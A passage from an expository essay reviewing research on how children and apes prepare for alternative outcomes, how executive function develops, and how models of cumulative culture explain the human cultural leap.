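The videos nearly eliminated the difference between the age groups. If the three-year-olds had copied one of the two women at random, there would have been only about a 3% chance of 17 or more of the 24 covering both exits. So they probably preferred Suzy's method, which 96% of them used on the second trial.

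However, a child who imagines only one outcome could also choose Suzy. If she pictures the marble coming out on the left, she might prefer Suzy because Suzy always had a hand there, while Jane had covered the left only once. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe noticed a version of this problem, so in a third experiment they cut the marble out of the videos and showed only the women placing their hands. Even so, 83% of three-year-olds chose Suzy. The researchers think it very unlikely that the children were imagining a marble as they watched. But the children had seen marbles fall earlier, and the final question was about catching one, so they might have imagined a marble when they were asked.

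The third experiment also tested whether children would copy Suzy when her method made no sense. They now faced two separate tubes, and the experimenter held a marble over one, so its exit was obvious. All but one of the 24 three-year-olds covered only that exit. This counts against blind copying, though the apparatus was new and the children had not seen either woman catch anything. A closer comparison would use the forked tube with one branch visibly blocked.

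The rise from 25% to 71% is hard to reconcile with the view that most three-year-olds completely lack what the task requires. A few short videos could give them an idea for an action, but probably not a new way of representing possibilities. It is less clear from the results how they represent those possibilities. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe say only that three-year-olds are more competent than researchers had thought, and that the concept of possibility may develop by degrees. They also accept that other abilities developing at this age, such as executive function, may limit children's performance.

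### Uncertainty about the present

Not knowing where a ball will go is similar to not knowing where it has gone. In *Children's reasoning about possible outcomes of events* (2025), Turan-Küçük and Kibbe compared these two kinds of uncertainty in 192 three- and four-year-olds. The children prepared for an event that had not happened yet, or for one that had already happened but whose outcome they did not know. In one experiment they were uncertain where an object was, and in the other what it was. The researchers found no difference between how the children prepared for future events and for events that had already happened.

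This suggests that three-year-olds' difficulty is not specifically with imagining the future, but it does little to help choose between the three explanations, because each can also apply to the present. A child can be wrong about where a ball is now, treat a guess about it as fact, or fail to think of an action that covers two hiding places. The result also shows a limit of the task as a test of foresight. If children use the same ability in both cases, covering two exits is evidence that they can deal with uncertainty, but not necessarily that they can think about time.

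Studies of even younger children require simpler actions or none. Redshaw and Ganea (2022), in *Thinking about possibilities*, describe pupil measurements suggesting that 14-month-olds can represent two mutually exclusive possibilities at once. Goddu, Sullivan and Walker (2021) found that 104 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months could keep more than one possible cause of an effect in mind. We would expect both results if the hard part is choosing an action. But Redshaw and Ganea point out that infants may register both possibilities without being able to reason about them. If so, the children in the tube task would still have a new ability to develop at three or four.

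### Apes at the tube

Redshaw and Suddendorf also tested great apes in 2016, and the apes did about as well as the two-year-olds. Some apes covered both exits after several trials, but all of them went back to covering one. The apes still did poorly when the experimenter made the food fall from whichever exit was uncovered, so that covering only one never caught it. In a study the following year, chimpanzees covered only one of two separate tubes when a person might drop food down either.

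The chimpanzees might have failed because of the apparatus. Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, repeated the 2017 experiment with six chimpanzees and added a condition in which food always fell from both tubes. Only four of the six ever covered both tubes, typically after at least 17 trials, and they often went back to covering one. Lambert and Osvath concluded that the task is not a valid test of whether apes can represent alternative futures.

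Their control has a weakness that Redshaw and colleagues had noticed when considering such a test for apes. If food falls from both tubes and the next trial follows quickly, an ape with one hand out still gets a piece every time, so it may not bother with the other hand. The chimpanzees may have found the posture awkward, or had too little reason to use both hands. In either case, they failed even without uncertainty, so their failure under uncertainty is uninformative.

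The same caution applies to results from other animals. Suddendorf and colleagues found no evidence that spider monkeys, capuchins or baboons can prepare for more than one possible future. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* reports that elephants tested alone performed much like two-year-old children.

### Two ropes and a thief

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, replaced the tube task with rope-pulling, which suits chimpanzees better. They hid a piece of apple in one of two containers, each on its own platform. A single rope ran through both platforms, with its two ends in the chimpanzee's room. The chimpanzee could bring both containers within reach by pulling both ends together. If it pulled only one end, the other end slid out of the room and it lost the other container.

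In the first experiment, six chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when the containers were opaque than when they were transparent. In the second, the containers were always opaque, and nine chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when they had not seen where the apple went. This difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.044). The chimpanzees were also less likely to open the second container if they had found apple in the first, so they did not seem to expect two pieces.

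Engelmann and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees must have represented both possibilities at once. Their results show that the animals took account of what they had not seen. But a chimpanzee could pull both ends because each container might hold food, without understanding that only one of them did. An animal that has just found some apple may also be less eager to keep looking. The experiment was also about the present rather than the future, since the apple was already in its place.

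Two years later, *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2023) tested how chimpanzees respond to uncertainty about a future event. Fifteen chimpanzees each faced two platforms with food on both. A human competitor dropped a stone through a tube above the platforms. If the stone hit a platform that the chimpanzee was not holding steady, the platform tipped and the food rolled towards the competitor. In one condition, the tube was straight and led to only one platform. In the other, it was forked, and the stone could hit either platform. Each chimpanzee had 16 trials in each condition.

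The chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials with the forked tube and on 49% with the straight one. When they held only one platform under the straight tube, they kept both pieces of food 86% of the time, so they usually knew where the stone would go. When they held only one under the forked tube, they kept both pieces 47% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. They did not improve over the trials, and losing food on one trial did not make them more likely to hold both platforms on the next.

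Redshaw and Suddendorf replied in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024) that a chimpanzee could succeed by wanting the food on the left *and* the food on the right, without understanding that the stone would hit the left *or* the right. The forked tube had an exit above each piece of food, which might have drawn the animal's attention to both. The original task has only one reward, so wanting two things cannot explain success there.

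The point about wanting both pieces applies only to the 2023 experiment, but the point about attention applies to the children's task too, since a forked tube has two noticeable exits. Engelmann and colleagues had already replied to a similar suggestion, that chimpanzees simply learn to respond to the number of exits, by pointing out that it would also undermine earlier studies with children.

### The U-shaped tube

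Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, went back to a single falling reward. They fixed an upside-down U-shaped tube to the bars of the enclosure, low down and with its ends 60 centimetres apart, so that two chimpanzees could sit at it side by side. They had expected individual chimpanzees to fail, and wanted to see whether pairs would do better by each covering one end. Each chimpanzee first practised catching food from a straight tube with one hand, then watched food fall from both ends of the U-shaped one.

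In the first session, 11 of 21 chimpanzees covered both ends on at least one of 18 trials, without demonstration or training. Four did it on at least half of the trials, and one did it on all 18. Pairs shared the tube in the way the researchers had predicted on only 12 of 684 trials. But after the sessions in pairs, individual chimpanzees covered both ends on 34% of trials, up from 21% before. Warren and colleagues attribute the increase to competition, because they found no general improvement with practice.

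These chimpanzees may have succeeded where others had failed because of the apparatus. They could lean on it while reaching, and the ends were in a more comfortable position. It may also have helped that no part of the tube led straight down from where the food went in, because chimpanzees and young children tend to expect things to fall straight down. Experience does not explain the result. Twelve of the chimpanzees had taken part in the experiment with the stone, but only seven of the twelve ever covered both ends, and the inexperienced animals did at least as well.

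With only one piece of food, the chimpanzees could not have been trying to get two. But Warren and colleagues note that the animals may have been attracted to both ends of the tube because food comes out of them, and reached for both regardless of where it was about to appear. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe's children did not do this with two separate tubes; nearly all of them covered only the exit that mattered. Nobody has yet published the same check on this U-shaped tube with chimpanzees. So the study shows that chimpanzees readily do what researchers took as evidence of understanding in four-year-olds, but not whether they do it for the same reason.

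### Do individuals pass all at once?

If preparing for two outcomes depends on a new kind of processing that takes over completely, each individual should cover both exits almost always or almost never. Warren and colleagues published scores for each chimpanzee, which provide a test of this prediction.

| Trials on which a chimpanzee covered both ends | First session alone | Last session alone |
|---|---|---|
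| None | 10 animals | 10 animals |
| 6% to 33% | 7 animals | 3 animals |
| 50% to 78% | 3 animals | 3 animals |
| 89% to 100% | 1 animal | 5 animals |

In the first session, nearly all the chimpanzees that ever covered both ends did so inconsistently. By the last session, the scores had moved towards two groups, with 15 of 21 animals at or near one extreme or the other. Between those sessions, Medina's score rose from 17% to 100% and Rutoto's from 0% to 94%, but Asega's fell from 100% to 50% and Indi's from 61% to 22%. These declines would be surprising if Asega and Indi had permanently acquired a new way of thinking. They may have understood the problem as well as before but been less motivated.

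The children's results also vary with age. Most four-year-olds in the 2016 study covered both exits on every trial. Of the 16 younger children who began with the forked tube in 2018, 12 got either the lowest or the highest score, nearly all of them the lowest. But when children did the forked tube after the two pipes, 9 of 16 varied from trial to trial.

Scores at the extremes are weaker evidence of a stage here than in the earlier example of children with 12 trials each. In that example, trials were assumed not to affect each other. On the forked tube they probably do, because a child who covers both exits catches the ball every time and has no reason to change. Suppose all children of one age have a 50% chance of thinking to use both hands on the first trial, and then repeat whatever they did first. About half will score 0 and the rest 12, just as if only half had entered a new stage.

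Researchers could avoid this problem by testing the same children on many days, with only one or two trials a day and other games in between, so that a child would be less likely to repeat her last response out of habit. None of the studies of children described here did this, so the sharp rise between ages three and four could come from either kind of change.

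## Executive function and the slow growth of planning

Children who fail the forked tube or token tests may have foresight but lack the control to act on it. If so, planning could improve slowly even if foresight appeared all at once, because control keeps developing until about age 18 or 20.

Psychologists measure executive function with separate short tasks for inhibition, working memory and switching. The flanker task, which Niebaum and Munakata describe in *Why Doesn’t Executive Function Training Improve Academic Achievement?*, measures inhibition. In a typical version for children, the child sees a row of fish in which the middle fish faces the opposite way from the others. She has to press the button on the side the middle fish is facing and resist pressing the button on the side the others face.

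The backward digit span is a common measure of working memory. *Promotion of Street-Dance Training on the Executive Function in Preschool Children* describes a version in which an experimenter says two digits and the child repeats them in reverse order. If the child succeeds, the experimenter goes on to three digits and then four. The best-known task for measuring switching in young children involves sorting cards.

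### Stating one rule and following another

In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, a child might sort cards showing red rabbits and blue boats into two piles, one marked with a blue rabbit and the other with a red boat. In the colour game, a red rabbit goes with the red boat. After several cards, the experimenter announces the shape game, in which a red rabbit goes with the blue rabbit. Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003), in *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood*, report that children of three and four typically keep sorting by colour, even though the experimenter repeats the new rules before every card. The same children point to the right place when asked where the rabbits go in the shape game. By five, children usually sort correctly. Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003) report that a substantial number of three-year-olds persist even after being told that they are wrong.

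Zelazo and colleagues explain this by the complexity of the rules a child can use. Each game has a pair of rules, such as "if it's red, it goes here; if it's blue, it goes there". To move between the games, a child needs a higher-order rule for choosing which pair to use, and to form that rule she has to reflect on knowing both pairs. A three-year-old can state either pair, but she cannot choose between them when they conflict, so she keeps using the pair she has just used. On this account, a child who switches for the first time has gained a new level of rule use, which would be a threshold in mechanism.

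Morton and Munakata (2002), in *Active versus latent representations*, explain the same behaviour with neural network models in which nothing new appears during development. An active memory holds the current rule in mind, while a latent memory is a bias left by earlier sorting. The child keeps using the old rule when the active memory is too weak to overcome this bias. She can still answer the question about rabbits because it doesn't mention colour, so there is no conflict and even a weak memory is enough. Active memory strengthens gradually as the prefrontal cortex develops.

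The accounts seem to predict different patterns of scores. If switching takes a new level of rule use, a child should get nearly all the cards right or nearly all wrong. If it takes a stronger memory, one might expect a long period of middling scores. The data look like the first pattern. In *Development of reference assignment in children*, 93% of the children sorted either all or none of the cards correctly after the switch. 25% of three-year-olds and 66% of five-year-olds switched. *The dynamics of development on the Dimensional Change Card Sorting task* (2011), which tested 93 children aged three to five, also concluded that a discontinuous change best describes development on the task.

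A graded memory can produce nearly the same scores, however. A simple formula, much cruder than Morton and Munakata's networks, shows how. Let *a* be the strength of the new rule in active memory and *b* the strength of the old bias, and let the chance of sorting a card by the new rule be

1 / (1 + exp(−10(*a* − *b*))).

If *b* is 0.5 and *a* grows steadily from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the chance of success rises from 5% to 27%, 73% and 95%. Only children in a narrow range of strengths would score in the middle. As with the forked tube, practice during the test could move even those children to the extremes. Suppose each card adds 0.1 to the strength of whichever rule the child has just used. A child who starts with an even chance then has about a 60% chance of sorting all six cards by the same rule, compared with 3% if practice had no effect. All-or-nothing scores are therefore weak evidence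 for a new level of rule use.

Some children score in the middle. Visser (2023), in *Dimensional Change Card Sort task*, fitted a statistical model with three groups: 65% of the children sorted about 95% of cards correctly, 16% sorted almost none correctly, and 19% sorted about 31% correctly. Visser asks whether the children in the middle were guessing or had changed rules partway through. A child who sorts four cards by the old rule and the next two by the new one scores 33% without guessing, so researchers need the order of the answers as well as the total to distinguish the two.

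Changing the amount of conflict is a better test because it can make a card easier to sort without changing the structure of the rules. Diamond, Carlson and Beck tested 57 children aged two and a half to three and a half. When the card's background was coloured instead of the object on it, about twice as many children switched, and they succeeded about six months earlier. A child who could not form a higher-order rule should have failed both versions. The result fits the view that a weak memory can be enough when there is less conflict. It also fits the proposal of Kirkham and colleagues that children cannot inhibit their attention to the first dimension.

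Blackwell, Cepeda and Munakata (2009), in *When simple things are meaningful*, tried to separate memory from inhibition. They used a harder game with three rules, in which 30 of 42 children aged about six kept to the first rule and 12 switched. The children then answered questions about stripes and dots, with no second dimension to ignore, so a stronger memory of the rule should have helped them but inhibition should not. The children who had switched answered faster, even after the researchers controlled for age and general speed. The two groups learned a separate guessing game equally quickly, so the switchers were probably not just brighter or more motivated. Blackwell and colleagues also left out four children who switched in one game but not in the other. These children are hard to explain under Zelazo's account, since the two switches require rules of the same structure.

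The bias toward the old rule can last for weeks. Garcia and Dick (2013), in *Stuck in the moment*, waited a week or a month before asking preschoolers to sort by the second rule, and 70% still used the first, even after a month. No child keeps a rule actively in mind for a month, so something more like Morton and Munakata's latent memory must be involved.

There is also evidence for Zelazo's account. Most three- and four-year-olds could use four rules at once if the rules did not conflict, so limited memory alone does not explain their failures. In an advanced version of the task, children sort by colour if a card has a black border and by shape if it does not. *The Development of Flexible Problem Solving* reports that four-year-olds who pass the simple game typically fail this one, as do many five-year-olds, but six-year-olds manage it. A further level of rules would explain the delay, but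 so would the greater demand on memory, since the child must now keep both games in mind and choose between them for each card.

Zelazo and colleagues revised their theory to include the lasting activation of old rules, which brings it closer to Morton and Munakata's. Buss and Spencer (2014) got a model to switch rules by making its attention to colour and shape gradually stronger and more precise. The models show that a sharp change in card sorting can happen without a new kind of processing, though they do not prove that children work this way. The experiments on conflict favour a graded cause for at least part of the change.

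### Waiting for the cue or preparing for it

Older children also differ from younger ones in when they use control. Suppose a child must press the left button if she sees a dog and then an apple, and the right button for any other pair of pictures. Suppose also that apples usually follow dogs. With proactive control, she gets ready to press left as soon as she sees the dog. With reactive control, she waits for the second picture and then recalls the first. The two methods lead to different mistakes. A child who prepares tends to press the wrong button when a pear follows the dog, because she is already set to press left. A child who waits has more trouble when an apple follows a cat, because she associates apples with the left button and has to think back to the cat.

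In 2009 Christopher Chatham, Michael Frank and Yuko Munakata gave a task of this kind to children aged three and a half and eight, and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The eight-year-olds made the effort during the wait between the two pictures, while the younger children made it after the second picture appeared. The researchers described the younger children's control as qualitatively different from the older children's.

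Comparing two ages four and a half years apart cannot show how the change happens. Lucenet and Blaye (2014), in *Age-related changes in the temporal dynamics of executive control*, compared 29 five-year-olds with 28 six-year-olds. They found signs of a change from reactive to proactive control among the five-year-olds, and gradual improvement both during that year and between five and six. Ji, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Developmental Changes in Cognitive Control Engagement in Chinese Preschoolers*, tested the same 60 four- and five-year-olds twice within five months. Their control improved but remained mainly reactive.

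Preparing and recalling are different ways of doing the task, so in one sense this is a change of kind. But a child whose memory fades too soon does not need a new ability to begin preparing. Preparing becomes worth the effort as her memory comes to last through the wait. Children also move between the two methods. Freier, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that children became more proactive when they chose their own goal for the task. They must have been able to prepare before they did so regularly, which resembles Siegler's overlapping waves more than a stage. Chatham himself told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that many seemingly abrupt, stage-like transitions could result from continuous changes in the brain.

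The children in these tasks prepare only a few seconds ahead for one of two button presses, which takes much simpler planning than packing a bag.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Puzzles with many steps come closer to everyday planning. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of discs on one of them and the largest disc at the bottom. The solver must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Before she can move the largest disc, she has to get all the others onto the spare peg, and afterwards she has to move them all again. If *T*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* discs, then

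*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1.

Moving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7, four need 15 and five need 31.

Because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, a steady gain in memory can produce uneven progress. A hypothetical child who works out every move in advance might hold three moves in mind at four and gain two more each year. A second child might remember goals instead of moves. To move the big disc, she must first clear the middle one, and to clear the middle one, she must first shift the small one. She needs to hold at most one goal per disc, and her capacity might be two goals at four and grow by half a goal a year. The table shows when each child could first solve each puzzle in the fewest moves.

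| Discs | Fewest moves | Age when holding every move | Age when holding goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 18 | 10 |

The ages are invented, and in both cases memory grows at a constant rate. But a researcher who recorded only the hardest puzzle solved would see sudden jumps. The first child would stay at four discs for eight years and then manage five. A finer measure, such as the number of moves the child can plan, would show steady growth. This child could plan the first 11 moves of the four-disc puzzle at age eight and the first 13 at age nine.

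A better method can also cause a jump. If the first child discovered at ten that she could remember goals instead of moves, and could hold as many as the second child, she would go straight from four discs to five with no improvement in memory. A researcher could not tell from the hardest puzzle she solved whether she had gained a new method or a little more memory. Children can also look at the board between moves and undo their mistakes, so they may finish a puzzle they could not have planned in full. Counting extra moves helps to detect this, because trial and error usually takes more of them. A small chance of a slip at each move adds up over a long puzzle, so a child who understands the method perfectly may still fail with five discs.

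Tower puzzles are usually part of larger test batteries, and scores on them keep rising well after the age at which children pass the spoon test. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) includes two such puzzles, and in the sample of 588 people who took one of them, scores improved significantly with age. Researchers disagree about when the improvement ends. *The longitudinal development of social and executive functions* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which planning was still improving between late adolescence and early adulthood.

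### A curve that levels off at 18 to 20

Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues pooled data from four American samples, covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 23 measures from 17 tasks. Twenty of the measures changed significantly with age, and they followed much the same curve. Performance improved quickly from 10 to 15 and slowly from 15 to 18, then reached adult levels between 18 and 20. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.142 standard deviations a year between 10 and 15, compared with 0.023 between 18 and 20. Almost all of the improvement in speed came before 18.

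This curve shows no sign of a threshold in performance, although an average can hide sudden changes in individuals. Two of the samples, with 1,027 participants in total, followed the same people over time, but the researchers fitted smooth curves to the group. The data also start at age eight, so they cannot show how control grows between ages three and five, when children begin to pass the card sort and the forked tube task.

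The similar curves might mean that one general ability is maturing, but the evidence is mixed. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues could predict, on average, nearly three quarters of the change with age on each measure from a person's scores on other tasks. However, two abilities that grow for separate reasons would also predict each other to some extent, as a child's height predicts part of the growth in her vocabulary. A single general factor explained only about 22% of the differences in people's scores. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* (2025), which followed Chinese adolescents, found three separate components from age 11 to about 15 and two after that.

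In *Rethinking Executive Function and Its Development* (2020), the psychologist Sabine Doebel objects to the idea of general components. She argues that children acquire skills in using control for particular goals, and that these skills depend on what they know, believe and value. A girl who keeps pressing the wrong button for a row of fish may stay perfectly still behind a curtain during hide-and-seek, because she understands the game and wants to win. Her score with the fish would then be a poor measure of how well she can control herself when it matters to her.

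Freier's finding that children prepare more for a goal they have chosen supports Doebel's view, and so do the results of training. Practice on laboratory tasks doesn't help children at school, as it should if it strengthened a general ability. Niebaum and Munakata try to explain why, and think it more promising to encourage children to use the control they already have.

*The cultural construction of “executive function”* takes the objection further, arguing that the usual tests may measure culture-specific skills. It compares children aged 5 to 18 in a society with universal schooling to children who live wholly outside such societies. At school, children often have to follow arbitrary rules about things of no practical use, as they do on these tests. The curve that levels off at 18 to 20 may therefore describe people who went through American schools better than it describes humans in general.

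On Doebel's view, children could still improve with age on many tasks together, because they acquire much of the relevant knowledge at the same time. Zelazo and Carlson (2022), in *Reconciling the Context-Dependency and Domain-Generality of Executive Function Skills*, argue that the skills can be general even though a person always uses them for some goal in some setting. The two views differ most in what they imply for a single test. If control is largely general, a child who fails the card sort should also have trouble passing up a treat to save a tool. If control depends on goals and knowledge, the card sort is a poor guide to how the child will handle the treat. Comparisons between species face the same problem, since a raven's success in passing up food for a stone may not show how well it controls itself in other situations.

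### How well control predicts foresight

To prepare for the future, a child may need inhibition to leave the attractive object on the tray, working memory to remember the locked box, and switching to stop thinking about the game in front of her. If these demands are large, children with better executive control should do better on tests of foresight than other children of the same age.

Comparing children of the same age matters because almost every ability improves between three and five. If control and foresight each correlated at 0.5 with age and had no other connection, they would still correlate at 0.25 with each other. In a group of mixed ages, that correlation could look like a direct link.

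The best direct evidence so far comes from Miller and colleagues, who tested executive function and language in the children who had to choose between a pencil and a paperclip for a later problem. Older children did better on most of the tests, but neither executive function nor language correlated with choosing the right tool.

This result does not rule out a moderate link, because each child made only one test choice, between two tools. The four- and five-year-olds' 75% success rate could mean that half of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, in which case a third of the correct choices were lucky. That much guessing would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 to about 0.17, which a study of 87 children would detect only about a third of the time, although it would probably have detected a very strong link.

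Research on remembering to do things later might help, since saving a tool is useless if the child forgets to use it. *How do the cognitive processes matter in the event-based preschoolers’ prospective memory?* (2024) combines tests of this kind of memory with tests of control, but it shows how hard control is to measure in the youngest children. Before the sorting game with borders, each child had to sort at least five cards correctly by colour and five by shape. Forty-one children could not, including 18 two-year-olds and 12 three-year-olds. Because many of the youngest children cannot begin the game, it is of little use for explaining why they fail at foresight.

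Even recent work has left the gap largely open. *Do Intellectually Gifted Children Have Better Planning Skills?* (2025) calls planning the pinnacle of executive function but notes that most studies of executive function leave it out. Ji and colleagues (2025) tested control repeatedly but did not test foresight. Adding several spoon tests to a design like theirs, with different objects each time, would show whether the children whose control improves first are also the first to start saving what they will need. Researchers could also vary the demand for control by placing a treat beside the right tool for only some children. If three-year-olds chose well without the treat but badly with it, their difficulty would lie in control rather than foresight.

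## Cumulative culture and the human leap

At two and a half, a human child usually covers only one exit of the forked tube, much as an ape does, and she is years away from packing her own bag. Individual apes and very young children differ modestly on many tests, but human societies have writing, medicine and aircraft and can do enormously more than ape societies. Writers who speak of the human leap are referring to this contrast, and some treat it as a precedent for AI. The usual explanation is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

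### The same tests for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes were all at least three years old. Ten tasks were about the physical world and six were about other individuals. The children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have evolved special skills for learning from their group.

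| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward that changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Pulling in a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Finding a reward from a person's cues | 84% | 63% | 65% |
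| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that young children already have unusual skills for learning what their group knows. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

The social gap between children and chimpanzees depends heavily on the demonstration task, which appears to count for a third of the social score even though it had only three trials. Without it, the gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. The demonstrator was also human, which may have favoured the children, though Herrmann and colleagues found no sign in earlier studies that this matters.

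The children did better than the apes on five of the six social tasks, and on three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* incorrectly reports that they did better only at social learning. Given these results, Herrmann and colleagues allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's goals. The children were also better at inhibition. In all three species, individuals with better inhibition scored higher on the physical tasks but not on the social ones.

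A tie on the physical tasks does not show equal ability, because the tasks may be too easy or too coarse to detect some important differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that the results of 18 macaques and baboons were largely comparable to those of apes. Yet monkeys have done much worse than apes at saving tools.

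### Why faithful copying matters

Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Accurate copying preserves an improvement until somebody adds another. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of hafting, or fixing a stone to a wooden handle or shaft, which often needs an adhesive and is extremely difficult to learn just by watching. Tomasello argues that people can pass on such techniques because teacher and pupil share a goal and attend to the same thing, as partners do when they hold each other to a joint plan.

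The benefits of sharing goals do not explain why only our ancestors came to do it. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits, so the advantages people now get from sharing goals cannot explain the first steps towards it.

The evolutionary anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives more weight to the number of people who share knowledge. In UBC News' *Where does creativity comes from?* (2016), he rejects the idea that innovation depends on individual geniuses, because inventions recombine and improve earlier findings. A larger group has more ideas to combine and is less likely to forget them.

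A large group of poor learners can preserve a technique better than a small group of good ones. Suppose that in each generation three people try to learn a technique, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The chance that all three fail is only 0.8%, but over 100 generations the group is more likely than not to lose the technique. If 20 people try in each generation instead, and each succeeds only 30% of the time, the technique has a 92% chance of lasting 100 generations.

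### A small change with a large effect

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, modelled how creativity and copying could together produce rapid growth. They concluded that copying is not enough by itself, and that culture grows exponentially only if existing culture makes people more creative. A simple equation shows why:

change in *x* per generation = *c* + (*d* − *l*)*x*.

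Here *x* is the number of techniques a group has, *c* is the number it invents from nothing each generation, *d* is the rate at which existing techniques lead to new ones, and *l* is the share it loses. If *d* is smaller than *l*, the number of techniques levels off at *c*/(*l* − *d*), where gains and losses balance, but if *d* is larger, the number keeps growing.

The table shows three groups that start with no techniques. In each generation, every group invents one technique from scratch (*c* = 1) and loses 10% of the techniques it has (*l* = 0.10).

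| *d* | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 500 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 20 | 20 | Levels off at 20 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 63 | 99 | Levels off at 100 |
| 0.11 | 10 | 170 | 14,377 | Grows without limit |

All three groups invent, copy and forget in the same way, so the threshold between 0.09 and 0.11 is in the consequences and not in the mechanism. It is also hard to see at first, because after ten generations, or about 250 years, an observer could still hardly tell the second group from the third.

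Better copying can have the same effect as more invention. If the second group reduced its losses from 10% to 8%, it would grow exactly as the third group does. But if *d* were 0, even a group that never forgot anything would add only one technique per generation. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) emphasises copying, whereas Enquist and colleagues emphasise creativity. Both matter in the equation, because growth depends on the difference between *d* and *l*.

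A culture can even start growing much faster without any change in these rates if people invent by combining existing techniques. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. If one pair in 5,000 yields something new in each generation, a group that starts with ten techniques needs about 540 generations to reach 20. It reaches 100 after about 955 generations and 1,000 after about 1,050. *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2020) describes the same "hockey-stick" shape in a model in which items can also disappear. A sharp bend like this could therefore appear in the archaeological record without any change in the brain.

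Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, object that such models make endless growth too easy because they assume that a group can improve only by adding techniques, when it might do better to simplify those it has. In their own simulation, one string of zeros and ones stands for a society's techniques and another for the problems it faces. A closer match gives the society more resources for changing either string, but longer strings take more resources to maintain. Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Endless growth was extremely rare and occurred only when techniques and problems evolved together.

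Their result makes it less likely that a group whose *d* rises slightly above *l* will keep growing forever. It still doesn't require a new mechanism, since the rare societies that kept growing had no process that the others lacked entirely. But the equation shows only that the leap could have happened without a new mental ability. The human brain roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, and *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* tests the idea that brains and culture drove each other's growth in a runaway process. If that is right, the rates of invention and loss changed because minds were changing too.

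### Learning what nobody in the group invented

A threshold in mechanism would be more plausible if only humans could learn from others what they cannot work out alone. Some researchers hold that apes never copy techniques. In their view, an ape may notice where another is feeding or what tool it is using, but invents the technique itself. Two experiments published in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn more than this from others.

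van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball in, and let it close. None of the 66 animals managed this in three months, although about 75 balls lay around the box. The box stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and keepers never found a ball inside it.

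The researchers then trained one female in each group to work the box. Over the next two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned to do it, all after watching at least nine successes from close by. Rachel learned after nine observations, but Maggie watched 289 times and never learned.

The researchers' statistical model of who had watched whom supports social learning, but it puts the share of learning that was social anywhere from 19% to 100%. The contrast with the earlier months is stronger evidence, but the setup had also changed. The box was now fixed to the mesh of the indoor building, and a person stood behind it to deliver the food. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the technique or learned something simpler, such as which objects mattered.

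Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a box with two tabs. To reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, and then push a red one. Bees in three colonies failed to open any boxes in 12 or 24 days. Even training a demonstrator took about two days and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging beside a demonstrator, without a reward for the first step.

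All five successful bees had followed a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately succeeded. This difference is suggestive at best, since a split this extreme would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the method made no difference. Bridges and colleagues think that a bee following close behind a squeezing demonstrator was in effect squeezing too, so it could have learned the technique without imitating anything. A bee can therefore pass a test that some researchers thought only humans could pass, and may do so by simple means.

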